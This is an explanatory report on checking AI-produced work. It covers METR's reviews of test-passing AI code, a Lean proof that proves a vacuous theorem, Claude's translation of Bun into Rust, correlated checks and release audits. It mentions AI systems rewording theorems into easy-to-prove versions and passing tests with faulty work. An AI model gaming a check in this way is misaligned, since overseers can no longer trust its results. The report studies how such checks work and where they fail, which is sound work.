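METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a small first comparison in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours each on average. The model's changes passed hidden tests written by those programmers 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes, including 4 that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

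| Fault | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The changes that passed were much more likely to work, but they had the other faults about as often as the changes that failed. METR estimated that each would need another 26 minutes of a person's time. Four changes is a small sample, though, and if half of all test-passing changes were acceptable, four rejections in a row would still happen 6% of the time. The reviewers weren't maintainers, and they didn't review any human work for comparison.

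In March 2026, METR published a larger study that dealt with these problems. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Of those changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which changes came from people. Their projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers now accepted 68% of them.

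METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI changes that had passed. METR divides this figure by the human baseline to allow for inconsistent reviewing, which raises it to about 55%. Even then, nearly half the passing changes would be unacceptable.

This division is a simple case of the Rogan–Gladen correction. It treats the maintainers as an imperfect check that passes 68% of good changes and no bad ones. If they also passed 10% of bad ones, the share of good changes would be 47%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain. Its Wilson interval for 47 changes runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted share between about 46% and 69%. METR's own intervals omit this uncertainty.

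Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards, which might not matter to a company that only wanted a working script. But they rejected others because the code broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests. The mix of problems varied between models. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional changes that passed had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality.

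Maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found good work for only one issue. With so few issues, the true share with good work could be as high as 18%, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's findings about faulty tests.

The study is somewhat harsh on the models, which had one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review. But it is also lenient, because METR told the maintainers not to insist on new tests. The newest model tested is about a year old. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, so the result is more useful for interpreting benchmark scores than for judging what AI systems can do.

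In other fields, how often work that passes is acceptable depends on the check. Experts rejected many of the maths solutions that passed Rao and colleagues' verifier after repeated attempts, but human raters accepted nearly 99% of the legal answers that passed the strict judge in *Beyond Case Law*.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

The strongest validator in general use is a proof checker such as Lean. Given a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from those axioms, barring a bug in the kernel, even if an unreliable AI system wrote the proof. In the terms used for test oracles, Lean is sound but not complete, because it rejects a correct argument that skips a step.

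But Lean checks the theorem as written, and somebody still has to decide whether it is the intended one. Suppose the company wants a proof that it never pays a supplier more than it owes. An AI system produces this, with amounts in pence:

```lean
theorem never_overpaid (owed paid : Nat) : owed - paid ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

In words, the amount owed minus the amount paid is never negative. Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem is useless because Lean's subtraction on `Nat`, the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), stops at zero. If the company owes £540.00 and pays £900.00, the result is 0, so the theorem holds however much the company overpays. The right condition is `paid ≤ owed`, and the theorem has to be about the payments that the company's software actually makes rather than any two numbers.

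Even with a proof of that condition, a payment could be wrong if the ledger was wrong. The system recorded Marlow's credit note as an invoice, so the ledger showed a debt of £1,260.00, and paying that amount would have satisfied the theorem.

A formal theorem can also go wrong if its assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction, or if a familiar term was given an unusual definition many lines earlier. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, which exposes gaps that the writer filled with a placeholder, but a person has to read the definitions.

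Formalisation still saves a lot of reading. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of them formalised. For a formalised result, a mathematician can compare the formal theorem and its definitions with the claim in the manuscript, without checking each step of the proof. For the others, someone has to follow the whole argument. A valid proof, formalised or not, doesn't establish that the result is new or important.

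A proof checker makes retrying safe only if the theorem stays fixed. If the AI system may also reword it, a million attempts will favour versions that are easy to prove, like the one above. So people should settle the formal statement before the search for a proof begins.

### A million assertions as the specification

Few programs have a formal specification, but many have a large test suite. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had such a test suite when its creator decided to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, another programming language. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the translation took 11 days.

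Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On Linux they made about 1.39 million assertions, or checks that a result is as expected. Sumner merged the Rust version on 14 May 2026, after it passed the whole suite on six platforms. Nobody had deleted or skipped a test, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running.

By 8 July, Bun's team had found and fixed 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an `assert`, a statement that checks a condition. Zig runs that statement in every build, but its Rust replacement runs only in the developers' debug build. In the build that users receive, the file never reached the list, so a feature for reloading web pages sometimes broke even though it worked in the debug build.

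Another fault appeared only in very large projects. The translation left a temporary value of 64 where the original used up to 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A third fault crashed the program on certain text files with an odd number of bytes.

Even a million assertions cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Users relied on many other decisions in the old program that nobody had tested, such as ignoring the odd byte. The suite also didn't keep bugs out of the old version. Sumner counts 128 in the last Zig release that the new version fixes.

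At least one test rejected better behaviour. It passed only if Bun gave an error when reading a file with 25,000 nested tables, because the old version couldn't handle that many. The Rust version used less memory for this, read the file successfully and failed the test.

Sumner and the rest of Bun's team work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the 19 regressions are only the known ones. Some evidence comes from outside the company. Willison (2026) confirmed that the Rust version was running inside Claude Code on users' computers. Prisma, which adopted the Rust version for its hosting service, found that it behaved better than the previous release under the conditions that mattered to the service, though parts of the code still needed auditing. Later release notes don't show how many regressions the translation caused. Bun lists 202 fixed issues in version 1.4.1, but some of these may be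 much older than the translation.

### When does a second check help?

The validator in the opening example passed 882 good records and 40 bad ones out of 1,000. Suppose the company adds a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks' mistakes are unrelated, the second passes about 864 of the good records and 16 of the bad ones, and the share of bad records among those passed falls from 4.3% to 1.8%. If the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, all 922 records pass again and the share stays at 4.3%.

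Most pairs of checks fall in between, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half the bad records have obvious faults, which each check misses 10% of the time, and half have subtle ones, which each misses 70% of the time. Each check misses 40% of bad records overall. Together, the checks miss 1% of the obvious faults and 49% of the subtle ones, or 25% overall, compared with 16% if their mistakes were unrelated. The share of bad records ends at 2.8%, even if the two checks were written independently.

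Checks written by one team also share the team's assumptions. Neither the arithmetic rule nor the gold dataset allowed for credit notes, and if the same people had written instructions for an LLM judge, they would probably have told it to check "the invoice" without mentioning credit notes. Checks that use the same model share its weaknesses. If the invoice system reads a smudged 1 as a 7, a judge built on the same model may well do the same. Even different models can have overlapping weaknesses, as the four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* did.

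In Bun's translation, two copies of Claude reviewed the work of each copy that wrote code. The reviewers were told to assume the code was wrong. They saw only the changed code and not the writer's reasoning, which removed one source of shared error. They caught serious faults, including one that released the same memory twice. But both the reviewers and the tests missed some places where similar code behaves differently in the two languages. Sumner doesn't say how many such mistakes the reviewers caught, so outsiders can't work out how far the reviewers shared the writer's blind spots.

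One remedy is a check from someone with different assumptions. According to Bun, version 1.4 adds 1,517 tests from the test suite of Node.js, an older program that Bun is meant to replace. The company could similarly check the AI system's work against monthly statements from suppliers such as Marlow, which keeps its own books and has no reason to repeat the system's mistakes.

A second check can be inaccurate overall and still help if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose 30 of the 40 bad records that pass the arithmetic rule name the wrong supplier, and a lookup of the VAT number catches all 30. Tested by itself, the lookup might stop only 30 of the original 100 bad records, half as many as the arithmetic rule. Together, the two checks leave 10 bad records, about 1.1% of what passes. That is fewer than would remain if the second check stopped 60% of bad records at random.

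The company's gold dataset has about 16 wrong records that the arithmetic rule accepts. The company can compare candidates by counting how many of these records each one catches, and it can add planted faults of the same kinds to enlarge the sample.

### A release gate with a published record

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports on a chatbot that answers questions about marketing data. For four weeks, a gate tested new versions of the chatbot on up to 133 questions. It promoted versions that met all five thresholds, rolled back those that fell below 70% of any threshold, and held the rest for a person to decide.

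| Measure | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | at least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Earlier context kept in research conversations | at least 90% | always 100% |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrive | under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers that cite a source when they need one | at least 80% | 50% to 100% |

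The gate promoted 36 of the 38 runs, held none, and rolled back the first two, in which only 50% of the relevant answers cited a source.

This record can't show how often the gate's decisions were correct. The chatbot was still in staging, a test environment, so there were no outside customers to report faults in the promoted versions. Maiorano notes that no promoted version led to a later rollback, which means only that later runs passed the same gate. The evidence that the two rejected versions were bad is also circular. Maiorano removed one measure at a time and found that the gate would have promoted both versions without the citation measure. This shows that the citation measure caused the rejections, but not that the rejections were correct.

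It also doesn't show that five measures are better than one. Four of them never fell below their thresholds, and the citation scores may rest on very few questions, since 86% could be 6 out of 7. Maiorano had merged two of the original six measures, "success" and "helpfulness", which were perfectly correlated because they used the same logic to detect faults.

The gate's own rules need checking too. The published pseudocode treats a low number as bad for every measure, including response time, so a gate that followed it would promote only versions that were too slow. The real gate must work differently, since it promoted fast versions.

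Maiorano did compare the gate with human opinion. Two people read 60 answers without seeing the gate's verdicts, 40 that had passed and 20 that had failed. The published agreement figures imply the following:

| Reader | Rejected, of the 40 that passed | Rejected, of the 20 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 6 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 |
| LLM judge | 9 | 7 |

The second person rejected 10% of the answers that passed and 10% of those that failed, so passing did not predict whether that reader would accept an answer. This result counts only weakly against the checks, because 16 of the 20 failures were for slowness, which a reader can't see in the text. But 10% to 15% of the passed answers were still unacceptable to a person. The judge objected to answers that broke off early or described features that didn't exist.

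### Arguing for a release

A gate's verdict is easier to assess when the team has written down what passing is supposed to establish. A release argument has four parts: a claim about the work, the evidence for it, the assumptions that connect the two, and the findings that would overturn the claim. Prisma's verdict on Bun is a good model for the claim because it covers only the conditions Prisma cares about. Sumner also treated merging and releasing the Rust version as separate decisions. Passing the test suite made him confident enough to merge it, but not yet to release it.

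Suppose the company has improved its invoice system and wants to let it make payments of up to £1,000 without a clerk's approval. The argument might be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next three months, fewer than 2% of these payments will have the wrong supplier, amount or date. |
| Evidence | The company replayed last month's documents. A clerk read 300 randomly chosen records that had passed every check and would have been paid without approval, and found one error. The system also passed the credit note test and its variants. |
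| Assumptions | New documents will resemble last month's. The clerk can recognise an error. Nobody changes the model, the instructions or the checks. Every check runs on every record. |
| Defeaters | Two errors in one week's audit. A supplier's statement that disagrees with the ledger. Credit notes above 5% of documents. Any change to the model. |

The number in the claim comes from the 300 records. One error among them puts the error rate below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. The credit note test can't improve that bound, but it covers a kind of document that would appear only about six times in the sample. The £1,000 limit caps the cost of each mistake but doesn't improve accuracy.

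Each defeater should have a consequence agreed in advance. Here the company would go back to having a clerk approve every payment until it had found the cause. Without such an agreement, people who want to keep the system running can explain away each bad sign.

Somebody also has to look for the defeaters. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes failures during which every measure in use looks normal. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, and no part of the system compared its answers with the airline's policy. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual review. The figure is only a rough guide, because the classification is one independent researcher's and the sample can't include incidents that nobody discovered.

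The company should therefore audit payments that passed every check. Each week a clerk could draw 25 of them at random, read each document and enter the record again before looking at the system's version. At two minutes each, this takes 50 minutes. Only about 20 credit notes arrive each month, so the clerk can read all of them.

| True error rate | Chance of two or more errors in one week's 25 | Chance within 12 weeks |
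|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 27% |
| 3% | 17% | 90% |
| 10% | 73% | almost 100% |

The audit would quickly expose a serious fault, but a rise in the error rate to 3% could go unnoticed for weeks. At that rate, if the system made 1,000 of these payments a month, about 90 would be wrong in three months. The first row shows that the rule also has roughly a one in four chance of stopping a system that performs as claimed. Reading 100 records a week, with a higher trigger, would distinguish the cases better but take four times the work.

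The clerk may also share a mistake with the people who built the gold dataset, such as counting payment terms from the wrong date. Rereading more records wouldn't reveal this, but a supplier's complaint about late payment might. After 12 weeks the clerk will have read 300 live records, which can serve as evidence for the next three months if nobody has changed the system in the meantime.
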